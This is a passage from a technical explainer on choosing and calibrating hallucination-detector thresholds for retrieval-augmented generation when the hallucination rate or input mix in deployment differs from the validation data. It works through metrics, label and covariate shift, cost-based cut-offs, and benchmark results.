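# Setting hallucination detector thresholds when deployment data differ from validation data

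## Detector scores, thresholds and the ways deployment data can differ

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions from a chosen body of documents. A retriever searches the documents for relevant passages, the system adds them to the prompt, and a generator (the language model) writes an answer from them. Many search assistants and company knowledge tools work this way. Retrieval reduces invented content but does not eliminate it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in legal research tools. It attributes the problem to passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact, documents that conflict, and models' poor use of material in the middle of a long prompt. Models also invent content when summarising a supplied article. On a public summarisation leaderboard in October 2026, the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and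 xAI models hallucinated in between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries, according to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

In this setting, a hallucination is an answer or claim that the supplied documents do not support. Groundedness, or faithfulness, is the degree to which the documents support an answer or claim, whether or not it is true. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that an answer can be correct about the world but have no basis in the documents, or follow the documents closely and repeat their mistakes.

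A hallucination detector gives each answer a score, with higher scores for answers more likely to be hallucinated. The system flags every answer that scores at or above a threshold and passes the rest. Teams usually choose the threshold using validation data, a set of answers that people have labelled as hallucinated or supported, and then apply it to live traffic, which has no labels. If the live traffic differs from the validation data, the error rates measured on the validation data may no longer hold.

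### Where the score comes from

Entailment models estimate the probability that one text follows from another, a task known as natural language inference. To score a whole answer, Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, finds the passage that best entails each sentence, takes the worst-supported sentence, and subtracts its probability from 1:

score = 1 − min over sentences ( max over passages P(passage entails sentence) )

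An answer whose three sentences reach 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 therefore scores 0.70. One weak sentence can raise the score of the whole answer.

Fine-tuned claim checkers are models trained on pairs of a document and a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a well-known family. GPT-4 wrote some of the training documents so that each fact in a claim needs two sentences to support it, and removing either sentence leaves a document that no longer supports the claim. The best of these checkers has 770 million parameters and came within a point of GPT-4 in accuracy at about a four-hundredth of the cost. Its output is higher when the document supports the claim better, so it must be reversed to give a hallucination score. HHEM, the detector from the RAG company Vectara, gives values from 0 to 1 and treats anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. It also needs reversing, so an HHEM value of 0.3 becomes a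 detector score of 0.7.

A general language model can also act as a judge when it is given a source and a claim and asked whether the source supports the claim. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible replies. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) as the degree of support. If "Yes" has probability 0.60 and "No" 0.20, support is 0.75 and the detector score is 0.25. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer questions of this kind with a probability and generate no text. Hobbs and Hinson found them in the top five places on the leaderboard of LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools eleven datasets of claims with human labels. Some judges return only a verdict, so a system built on one has no threshold to adjust.

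Embedding similarity takes the least compute of these approaches. An embedding model turns texts into vectors, and the score is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any passage. This relies on the assumption, described in the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), that a faithful output lies close to its sources in the vector space. A wrong date barely changes the vector, so the assumption is weak for small factual errors, which a detector needs to catch. On HaluEval, a set of subtly wrong answers written by ChatGPT, Sinha set a threshold meant to catch 95% of the hallucinations and found that it also flagged every supported answer. The entailment score did no better there. A small GPT-4 model acting as judge caught 67% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7% of the supported answers. With a threshold that caught the same 67%, embedding similarity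 would have wrongly flagged about 78%.

Other detectors use the generator's own token probabilities or internal activations, which requires access to the model. For any detector, the error rate on individual claims can differ greatly from the error rate on whole answers. For example, if a checker wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, its errors are independent, and one flagged claim is enough to flag an answer, it will wrongly flag 65% of ten-claim answers in which every claim is supported.

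### Error rates at a threshold

Suppose a company validates a detector on 1,000 labelled answers, 200 of them hallucinated. At the threshold it has chosen, the detector flags 160 of the 200 hallucinated answers and 80 of the 800 supported ones. The usual measures follow from these counts:

- Recall, the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, is 160/200 = 0.80.
- The false positive rate (FPR), the share of supported answers that it wrongly flags, is 80/800 = 0.10.
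- Precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, is 160/240 = 67%.
- Balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and (1 − FPR), is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85.

Hallucination is the positive class in all of these, but much of the literature counts "supported" as positive. Hobbs and Hinson, for example, tested two commercial decision models that each keep about 89% of supported claims and catch about 67% of unsupported ones. In the terms above, that is a recall of 0.67 and an FPR of 0.11. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention. Here it is 0.78, and the best LLM-AggreFact average in November 2026 was about 0.795. The company's detector thus does somewhat better than the best systems do on that benchmark's mix of tasks.

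### Ranking well and being calibrated

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves, so unlike recall and FPR, it does not depend on a particular threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Benchmark designers favour it because it lets them compare detectors with very different score ranges. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, objects that a deployed system has to make decisions, and the quality of those decisions depends on the threshold, which AUROC leaves out.

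Scores are calibrated if they work as probabilities, so 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are hallucinated. Calibration is independent of how well the scores rank answers, which AUROC measures. Halving calibrated scores ruins their calibration but doesn't change AUROC. A detector that gave every one of the company's validation answers a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated, because 20% of them are hallucinated, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

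A detector can have a high AUROC and still have low precision or F1 at a given threshold. The judge that Mulakkayala and colleagues used had an AUROC of 0.881 on claims from RAGTruth, a benchmark of RAG answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. At a threshold of 0.5 its recall was 0.86, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. If its scores had been calibrated on those claims, at least half of the flagged claims would have been unsupported, because each scored 0.5 or more. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that a decision model had a higher AUROC, 0.976, on multi-turn conversations, but an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of only 0.522 at the same threshold. Only 12 of the cases were hallucinations.

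### The same detector at a lower hallucination rate

The company now deploys its detector. The hallucination rate, π, is 5% over the next 10,000 answers, compared with 20% in the validation set. Recall and FPR have not changed.

| | Validation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Hallucination rate (π) | 20% | 5% |
| Hallucinated and flagged | 160 | 400 |
| Hallucinated and passed | 40 | 100 |
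| Supported and flagged | 80 | 950 |
| Supported and passed | 720 | 8,550 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Flag rate | 24% | 13.5% |
| Precision | 67% | 30% |

The detector flags 1,350 answers, of which 950 are supported. Reviewers used to find a real hallucination in two of every three flagged answers, and now find one in fewer than three of every ten. The detector works as well as it did before and still wrongly flags a tenth of supported answers, but supported answers now outnumber hallucinated ones by 19 to 1, up from 4 to 1, so false alarms make up more of what it flags.

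Two formulas connect these quantities:

flag rate = recall × π + FPR × (1 − π)

precision = recall × π / flag rate

The flag rate is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.24 in validation and 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.135 in deployment. The first formula is an identity, so it holds for any set of answers as long as recall, FPR and π are the values for that set. It is useful because the flag rate is the only term the company can observe without labels.

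A real detector, which Mulakkayala and colleagues used to select answers for repair, had almost exactly the same recall and FPR as the company's. On 2,700 RAGTruth answers, it flagged 740 of the 943 hallucinated answers (78.5% recall) and 176 of the 1,757 supported ones (10.0% FPR). Its precision was 81% because 35% of the answers were hallucinated. A precision figure is therefore of little use for predicting how a detector will perform elsewhere unless the hallucination rate is reported with it.

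### Three kinds of shift

X is the input, Y is the label (hallucinated or supported) and S is the score. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) gives the standard definitions of the two best-studied kinds of shift.

Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Hallucinations become rarer or more common, but hallucinated and supported answers each look the same as before. The cleanest cause is the way the validation set is built. Hallucinations are scarce in live logs, so a team may over-sample them to have enough to measure recall, and end up with 20% in validation against 5% in traffic. Repairing a search index that had been losing documents at random could have roughly the same effect, because fewer questions would reach the generator without a useful passage. Under label shift, the distribution of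 any score computed from X is also unchanged within each class, as Moreo notes, so recall and FPR carry over at every threshold, but precision and calibration do not. In the company's case, a score that corresponded to a 70% chance of hallucination at π = 20% corresponds to about 33% at π = 5%.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, if X is the question and the retrieved passages, and the generator is unchanged, covariate shift occurs when users who used to ask about short news items start asking about long technical manuals. The chance of a hallucination stays the same for any given question and set of passages, but more of the inputs are hard. In Vectara's tests of many models, hallucination rates were consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones, tended to rise with article length, and varied by subject. So covariate shift usually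 changes the overall hallucination rate, and a changed rate alone is not evidence of label shift.

Class-conditional score shift is a change in P(S | Y), the distribution of scores for hallucinated answers, supported answers, or both. It changes recall or FPR at a fixed threshold. A new generator is an obvious cause, because it may make subtler errors than the old one. Sinha's measurements on two datasets show how large the shift can be. In one, the hallucinations were answers swapped in from other questions, and they scored 0.49 on average, against 0.11 for faithful answers. On HaluEval, hallucinations averaged 0.33 and faithful answers 0.30. The threshold that caught about 95% of the swapped answers, 0.474, is a full standard deviation above the mean score of HaluEval's hallucinations, so it would miss most of them if their scores are even roughly symmetric. Because the swapped answers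 are artificial, the difference between the datasets is probably larger than a change of generator would usually cause.

These categories overlap. A change in the mix of inputs is a covariate shift, but it can also cause a class-conditional shift in the scores. Recall is an average over all the kinds of hallucinated answer in the traffic, so a change in the mix can alter it even if the detector performs the same on each kind. If recall is 0.90 on news items and 0.70 on manuals, overall recall is 0.80 when the hallucinations are split equally between the two and 0.74 when four-fifths come from manuals.

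The flag rate alone is not enough to tell these possibilities apart. A drop in π to 5% would explain the company's fall from 24% to 13.5%. But the flag rate would also be 13.5% if π stayed at 20% while recall fell to 0.475 and FPR to 0.05, since 0.475 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.135. In the second case, precision would be a reassuring 70%, but the detector would miss more than half of the hallucinations.

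### Why a score can lose its calibration under covariate shift

A calibrated score can become miscalibrated under covariate shift, even though the chance of a hallucination given the input stays the same. Inputs with different chances of hallucination can share a score, and the hallucination rate at that score is an average over them. If the mix of those inputs changes, the rate can change too.

Suppose 30 validation answers score 0.7, 10 based on news items and 20 on manuals. Five of the news-based answers and 16 of the manual-based answers are hallucinated. That is 21 of 30, or 70%, so the score is calibrated. In deployment the proportions reverse, with 20 answers based on news items and 10 on manuals. If the hallucination rate in each group stays the same, 10 of the news-based answers and 8 of the manual-based answers are hallucinated, or 60% of those scored 0.7.

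Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove the exact condition. A score keeps its meaning under covariate shift if and only if, at every score value s, the average of P(Y = 1 | X) over the inputs with that score is the same before and after:

E_validation[ P(Y = 1 | X) | S = s ] = E_deployment[ P(Y = 1 | X) | S = s ]

The theorem treats the score as a function of X, so X must include the answer if the detector also uses it. The condition can hold even when the inputs have changed a great deal. A score equal to P(Y = 1 | X) would always satisfy it, because all inputs with the same score would have the same risk. Real detectors' scores don't equal this probability, so whether the condition holds depends on whether the information missing from the score (document type, in the example) has shifted.

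Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, studies the same effect for any compressed version Z of an input X, and writes that "a covariate shift in X is not a covariate shift in Z". In his smallest example, two inputs compress to the same value. The source data contain both in equal numbers, and the target data contain only one. Z therefore has the same distribution in both datasets, but the outcomes that go with it differ, and reweighting by Z cannot correct for that. A detector score is also a compressed version of its input. In the company's logs, 30 answers scoring 0.7 would look the same before and after the change from manuals to news items, and a chart of the scores would show no difference.

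## Choosing a threshold on validation data

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more supported answers. Suppose the company compares the threshold it chose with a higher and a lower one on the same 1,000 validation answers.

| | High threshold | Chosen threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged (of 200) | 80 | 160 | 184 |
| Supported answers flagged (of 800) | 8 | 80 | 200 |
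| Recall | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| FPR | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Precision | 91% | 67% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 87.2% | 88.0% | 78.4% |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.695 | 0.85 | 0.835 |

Accuracy here is the share of all answers, hallucinated or supported, that the detector classifies correctly.

### Rules in common use

Many systems use a threshold of 0.5 without comparing alternatives on validation data. The Python library scikit-learn does this by default for classifiers that output probabilities, although its guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, calls such fixed cut-offs "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". On an uncalibrated score, 0.5 has no particular meaning. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, 74% of one entailment detector's scores fell between 0.9 and 1.0 whether or not the answer was hallucinated, so a threshold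 of 0.5 would classify all of those answers the same way. Another detector gave most answers scores between 0.05 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.5 would pass every answer in that range, although 39% to 69% of them were hallucinated.

Small changes in the detector can also affect F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. *Grounding Probes* (2026) compared two nearly equal weights for blending a detector's component scores. AUROC differed by only 0.0004, but F1 was 0.820 with one weight and 0.804 with the other because the scores had moved relative to the threshold.

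The most familiar rule that uses the labels is to choose the threshold with the highest accuracy. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric at two of them. Accuracy is a poor guide when hallucinations are rare. At the company's 5% hallucination rate in deployment, its detector is 89.5% accurate, but a detector that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate.

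Hallucination researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes F1. *InterpDetect* (2025), for example, did this for RAGAS and TruLens, two tools that use a language model to score faithfulness. Scikit-learn's threshold tuner maximizes balanced accuracy by default. This gives the same threshold as maximizing the Youden index (recall minus FPR), which is used in medical testing.

Other teams choose a threshold to meet a target. For a recall of at least 0.80, the company sorts the scores of its 200 hallucinated answers and sets the threshold at the 160th highest. For an FPR of at most 0.10, it sorts the scores of its 800 supported answers and sets the threshold so that at most 80 are flagged. Conformal methods add a formal guarantee to this kind of ranking. A precision target requires both groups, because precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. The company's chosen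 threshold meets a precision target of 65%, but the low one does not.

### Minimum expected cost

None of these rules asks what an error costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives one that does. Let p be the probability that an answer is hallucinated. Flagging it costs something if it turns out to be supported, and passing it costs something if it turns out to be hallucinated:

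expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

expected cost of passing = p × cost of a miss

Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. Suppose a reviewer's check costs $5 whether or not the flagged answer is hallucinated, and a hallucination that reaches a user of an internal tool costs $15. Catching that hallucination would still have cost $5, so missing it costs an extra $10. Checking an answer is therefore worthwhile when its probability of being hallucinated exceeds 5 / (5 + 10), or about 0.33. If the tool serves customers and an undetected hallucination costs $50, the extra cost of a miss is $45 and the threshold falls to 5 / (5 + 45) = 0.10.

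To apply these cuts, the company needs to know how likely an answer is to be hallucinated in each score range. Of the 88 validation answers above the high threshold, 80 (91%) are hallucinated. So are 80 of the 152 (53%) between the high and chosen thresholds, 24 of the 144 (17%) between the chosen and low thresholds, and 16 of the 616 (3%) below the low threshold. A cut of one in three therefore flags the top two groups, as the chosen threshold does. A cut of 0.10 also flags the third group, so the company should use the low threshold.

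Adding up the costs directly gives the same result. If each miss costs $10, errors cost a total of $1,240 at the high threshold, $800 at the chosen one and $1,160 at the low one. If each miss costs $45, the totals are $5,440, $2,200 and $1,720.

The probabilities do not have to be accurate everywhere. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a score supports the right decisions at a cut c if answers scored above c have a risk above c and answers scored below c have a risk below c. If the cut is 0.10, a score of 0.8 that should have been 0.9 leads to the same decision.

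### What the other rules assume about costs

If the detector outputs calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes accuracy is 0.5, because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The threshold that maximizes balanced accuracy equals the hallucination rate, π. When π is 20%, that threshold is 0.20, which is equivalent to weighting a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm.

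The cut for F1 depends on how good the detector is. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × hallucinations flagged / (answers flagged + hallucinated answers)

Flagging one more answer with probability p of being hallucinated adds 2p to the expected numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove the general result that the F1-optimal cut on a calibrated probability is half the best achievable F1, and so never exceeds 0.5. The company's best F1 among its three thresholds is 0.727, which gives a cut of 0.36 and is equivalent to counting a miss as 1.75 times as bad as a false alarm. A weaker detector whose best F1 was 0.40 would have a cut of 0.20, equivalent to counting a miss as four times as bad, even though the consequences of errors had not changed.

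A detector with no information flags every answer when its threshold is chosen to maximise F1. Suppose it scores all 1,000 validation answers at 0.20. Flagging them all yields an F1 of 0.33, and the threshold is half of that, 0.17, which every score exceeds. Lipton and colleagues also note that the decision on one answer depends on the others in the batch, since they determine the best F1. An organisation that knows roughly what its errors cost has little reason to base the trade-off between them on F1.

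### Which thresholds survive a change in the hallucination rate

Recall and FPR do not change under pure label shift, so a rule that uses only these two rates, with fixed weights, gives the same threshold for validation and deployment data. The table applies each rule to the company's three thresholds, first at the validation hallucination rate and then at the deployment hallucination rate.

| Rule | Best at π = 20% | Best at π = 5% | Reason |
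|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 0.80 | Chosen | Chosen | Uses only the scores of hallucinated answers |
| FPR of at most 0.10 | Chosen | Chosen | Uses only the scores of supported answers |
| Maximum balanced accuracy | Chosen | Chosen | Weights recall and FPR equally at any π |
| Maximum accuracy | Chosen | High | Weights misses by π and false alarms by 1 − π |
| Maximum F1 | Chosen | High | False alarms count for more as π falls |
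| Precision of at least 65% | Chosen | High | Supported answers make up more of those flagged |
| Minimum cost, miss at $10 | Chosen | High | The same score now means a lower probability |
| Minimum cost, miss at $45 | Low | Chosen | The same score now means a lower probability |

With many possible thresholds, the last five rules generally give a different one whenever π changes, though with few distinct scores a small change in π may leave the best one where it was. The formula for F1 in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) makes the dependence explicit:

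F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + FPR × (1 − π) / π)

The ratio (1 − π) / π is 4 in validation and 19 in deployment. At the chosen threshold, F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.43. The high threshold is now better, with an F1 of 0.50.

Under the cost rule, the threshold on the true probability of hallucination stays the same because the costs haven't changed, but a different raw score now corresponds to it. An answer whose score meant a 70% chance of hallucination in validation now has about a 33% chance, just below the threshold for the internal tool. If the company keeps using the validation probabilities, it will pay for many reviews that aren't worth $5.

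An unchanged threshold isn't necessarily the right one. Balanced accuracy gives the same threshold at π = 5% only because it now weights a miss as heavily as 19 false alarms, up from 4. Holding recall at 0.80 also leaves the threshold unchanged, but precision drops to 30%.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this on 30 medical image tasks. They resampled the deployment test sets to create class imbalances of up to 10 to 1, which changes the class frequencies but not the mix of images within each class. On the 24 two-class tasks, cut-offs tuned on balanced development data were no longer optimal for accuracy or F1. Without recalibration, F1 differed from its development value by up to 0.46. This result follows from the arithmetic above, so it should apply to any detector under label shift, including hallucination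 detectors.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A calibrator is a function, fitted on labelled answers, that converts raw scores to probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses a version that works on the log-odds of the score s, log(s / (1 − s)):

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × log-odds(s) + b)))

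Platt scaling picks the a and b that make the observed labels most likely. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.52 and a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.27. If the score is already calibrated, a = 1 and b = 0 leave it unchanged. Platt scaling preserves the ranking of the answers when a is positive, and it is hard to overfit because it has only two parameters. However, it can correct only distortions that fit the curve.

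Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of hallucination never falls as the score rises. It fits a step function to the labels by least squares. Where a group of higher-scoring answers contains a smaller share of hallucinations than the group below it, the algorithm merges the two and assigns them their combined share. If the company's detector could output only four values, one for each of the groups above, isotonic regression would assign them 0.91, 0.53, 0.17 and 0.03. Isotonic regression can correct any monotonic distortion, but scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* recommends it only with more than about 1,000 samples. It also gives all answers on the same step the same probability. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfitted the combined scores of several language-model judges, which took few distinct values, and that Platt scaling was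 the most robust default.

The company's 1,000 answers are at the low end of the sample sizes suited to isotonic regression, so Platt scaling is safer. With either method, the company should fit the calibrator on answers that were not used to train the detector. Both methods also produce probabilities that reflect the validation set's hallucination rate, so the probabilities are correct for π = 20% and too high at 5%.

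The third option is to search the raw scores for the threshold that performs best under the chosen rule, without fitting a calibrator. This requires no assumption about the shape of the curve and is enough if the costs and the hallucination rate are stable, but a calibrator is more useful if they change. If the cost of a miss rises from $15 to $50, a company with calibrated probabilities only has to lower its threshold from 0.33 to 0.10, while a company with a single fitted threshold has to repeat the search on its labelled data.

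### Thresholds on three faithfulness scores

Raw faithfulness scores can make some targets unreachable. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several thresholding methods on UpTrain, RAGAS and DeepEval. All three tools use a language model to split an answer into claims and check each against the documents. The score is roughly the share of claims that pass, though UpTrain counts ambiguous claims as half. The team used GPT-4o mini as the checker on 7,703 labelled examples from the HaluBench benchmark. Five times, they chose thresholds on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest.

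Sarmah and colleagues set a "confidence level", the share of supported answers that should pass, so a level of 95% corresponds to an FPR target of 5%. The simplest method takes the threshold directly from the sorted scores. The table gives this method's results, with the FPR measured on test data in brackets. The scores are reversed here so that a higher score means an answer is more likely to be hallucinated.

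| Target FPR | UpTrain | RAGAS | DeepEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 (18.4%) | 0.33 (15.0%) | 0.51 (19.5%) |
| 10% | 0.50 (6.8%) | 0.50 (6.4%) | 0.80 (9.1%) |
| 5% | 0.67 (4.1%) | 0.69 (4.9%) | Flags nothing |
| 2.5% | Flags nothing | Flags nothing | Flags nothing |
| 1% | Flags nothing | Flags nothing | Flags nothing |

At the strictest levels, the faithfulness threshold fell to 0 and every answer passed, probably because of tied scores. An answer with a handful of claims can receive only a few different scores, and some supported answers score 0. On UpTrain, even a threshold of 0.07 wrongly flagged 2.7% of supported answers. Getting that rate below 2.5% requires passing answers that score 0, which means passing every answer.

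More elaborate methods did not solve this. At the 20% target, estimating a smooth score distribution for each class and applying Bayes' rule gave an FPR of 16.0% on UpTrain but only 4.4% on DeepEval, far stricter than requested. At the 2.5% target, this method and three fitted calibration curves, including Platt scaling, also gave thresholds of 0 on DeepEval and RAGAS. Treating the scores as normally distributed gave limits below 0 and above 1, because the scores cluster at both ends of the range. Even the conformal threshold for RAGAS was 0 at the 99% level.

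The comparison's measure for the non-conformal methods was the share of supported answers that passed. A threshold that flags nothing scores perfectly on this measure, so anyone setting an FPR target should check recall at the resulting threshold before using it.

### A favourable case

Calibration and thresholding can work very well when the test data resemble the data used for fitting. In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) combine two entailment models with simple text features such as length and word overlap. A small classifier turns these into a score, which they calibrate with Platt scaling for question answering and isotonic regression for summarisation and dialogue. They choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a precision of at least 70%.

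The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the predicted probability of hallucination and the actual share of hallucinations, across groups of answers with similar scores. The reported accuracy implies that half of the answers are hallucinated, and the FPR is calculated from that share.

| Task | Threshold | Calibration error | Precision | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
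| Question answering | 0.395 | 0.005 | 98% | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Summarisation | 0.377 | 0.011 | 71% | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Dialogue | 0.421 | 0.013 | 71% | 0.78 | 0.32 |

The summarisation threshold is close to half the best F1 (0.388), as the theorem predicts. The dialogue threshold is above half of its F1 (0.370), probably because the precision requirement raised it. Although well calibrated, the detector does not separate supported from hallucinated answers well on either task, and it flags about a third of the supported ones. If recall and FPR stayed the same at the company's 5% hallucination rate, precision would be 76% for question answering and only 12% for summarisation.

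All of these results come from HaluEval, for which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers and selected the most plausible ones (*HaluEval*, 2023). *Chainpoll* (2023) rejected the dataset as unrepresentative of natural hallucinations and noted that the hallucinated answers in its question-answering part were typically much longer than the clean ones. A detector that uses length as a feature can exploit this difference. Sinha's entailment score, which does not use length, did far worse on HaluEval. Removing the text features from HALT-RAG lowered F1 by only 1.3 points, but Goswami and Kurra ran that test on summarisation.

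The classifier made each prediction on answers it had not trained on. But Goswami and Kurra describe fitting the calibrator to those same predictions, so the calibration errors they report are probably too low. The source documents were also clean and relevant. The 0.005 is best read as what calibration can achieve on familiar data, and is weak evidence of how well it would work in a live system with a noisy retriever.

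### How precise is a threshold fitted on 200 hallucinations?

Even without any shift, a validation set gives only estimates of recall and FPR. The company's detector caught 160 of 200 hallucinated answers, and the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from 0.74 to 0.85. Of the 500 hallucinations in deployment, the detector would be expected to miss about 75 to 130, compared with 100 if its recall were exactly 0.80. The interval for the FPR is narrower, from 0.08 to 0.12, because the validation set has more supported answers. If the set had contained only 20 hallucinated answers and the detector had caught 16, the interval for recall would run from 0.58 to 0.92.

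The threshold itself also varies from sample to sample. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this with questionnaire scores from 44,503 people, 10% of whom had major depression. In the full data, balanced accuracy was highest at a threshold of 8 points out of 27. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes and found the best threshold in each sample. With 100 people per sample, about 10 of them depressed, the thresholds ranged from 2 to 21, and the recall measured at them was too high by 6.4 percentage points on average. With 1,000 people per sample, about 100 of them depressed, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 11, and recall was too high by 1.8 points on average.

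The company has about twice as many positive cases as those larger samples, so its threshold should be somewhat steadier. But the same bias applies if it picks the threshold and measures recall on the same answers. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cut-off at 8 in advance, the average bias nearly disappeared.

Cross-validation reduces the bias without requiring a separate test set. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* splits the labelled answers into ten parts, picks a threshold on nine, measures it on the tenth and averages the results over ten rounds. The company could do the same with its 1,000 answers and get a less biased estimate of recall, but the estimate would still be based on 200 hallucinations, so the interval would be about as wide.

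## Do scores and thresholds carry over from one dataset to another?

A confidence interval for recall assumes that new answers come from the same source as the labelled ones. A different dataset can cause two further problems. The detector may rank answers less accurately, so that no threshold separates hallucinated answers from the rest as well as before. Or it may rank them just as well but score them all higher or lower, so that the old threshold flags too many or too few. Benchmarks offer evidence on both problems because they combine datasets with different documents, tasks and hallucination rates.

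### One threshold for all datasets or one for each

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) introduced AggreFact, a benchmark that combines human labels from nine datasets of machine-written news summaries. The summaries come from either CNN/DM, where they run to several sentences, or XSum, where they are single sentences that paraphrase heavily. For each detector, Tang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on each dataset's validation data, separately for older and newer summarisation models. The average best threshold was higher on CNN/DM than on XSum for every detector and every generation of model.

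These detectors give higher scores to better-supported summaries. If the scores are reversed so that higher means less supported, the best threshold is lower on CNN than on XSum. Tang and colleagues attribute this to summary style. XSum summaries reword the article so much that even accurate ones look weakly supported, while CNN summaries stay closer to the source, so a small departure from it may be an error. A score of 0.4 could therefore be normal for a supported XSum summary but suspicious for a CNN one.

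But separate thresholds did not always help. On CNN summaries from the newest models, four of the five trained detectors had higher balanced accuracy with a single threshold than with one for each source dataset. QAFactEval, for example, scored 67.8% with a single threshold and 61.6% with separate ones. On XSum, separate thresholds gave about two points higher balanced accuracy for four of the five. The two settings average their results differently, so the comparison is rough. Small samples are a likely reason for the CNN result. The CNN validation data held only 459 summaries from the newest models, divided among several datasets, and thresholds fitted on so few examples are unstable.

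*MiniCheck* took the opposite approach two years later. Its main results use the midpoint of each detector's score range, usually 0.5, as the threshold on all ten datasets originally in its benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. The aim was to build checkers that work on a new task without tuning. According to the paper, most checkers give scores near the ends of the range, so small changes to the threshold have little effect.

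The best checker in the MiniCheck paper lost only 0.4 points of balanced accuracy when its threshold was left at 0.5 instead of tuned. SummaC-Conv, an older entailment detector, lost 9.2 points, as did a version of MiniCheck trained without the paper's synthetic documents. How much a detector depends on its threshold therefore varies with its training, and a team can't assume that 0.5 is safe for one detector because it was safe for another.

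In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) returned to tuning a separate threshold, to two decimal places, for each dataset in LLM-AggreFact, which by then had eleven. They trained their checkers on claims that combine several facts from a document. They argue that a single threshold may understate what a detector can do, and that commercial products from Google and Amazon already let customers adjust the threshold. They leave the calibration needed for a unified threshold to future work, but their appendix repeats the test with a threshold of 0.5 for comparison.

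| Detector | Average, 0.5 | Average, tuned | CNN, 0.5 | CNN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 61.0% | 69.8% | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.7% | 70.0% | 51.1% | 62.7% |
| AlignScore | 70.5% | 72.5% | 52.4% | 63.5% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 75.0% | 75.5% | 69.9% | 70.1% |
| FactCG-FT5 | 75.0% | 76.7% | 62.8% | 69.8% |
| FactCG-DBT | 75.6% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 73.8% |

Tuning the threshold has a larger effect on some datasets than the average suggests. At a threshold of 0.5, AlignScore is barely better than chance on CNN, but tuning adds 11 points. Its scores did contain information about which summaries were hallucinated, but 0.5 was a poor cutoff for them. On WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims and the sources they cite, tuning raises FactCG-DBT from 74.2% to 80.9%.

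Tuning also affects the paper's main comparison. Lei and colleagues report that FactCG-DBT outperforms GPT-4o, which averages 75.9%. FactCG-DBT scores 1.3 points higher than GPT-4o with tuned thresholds, but 0.3 points lower with a threshold of 0.5.

Tuning the threshold for a dataset requires labelled answers from that dataset. The company has none from its live traffic, so the 0.5 columns are closer to its situation on the day it deploys.

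### Fitting a threshold on other datasets

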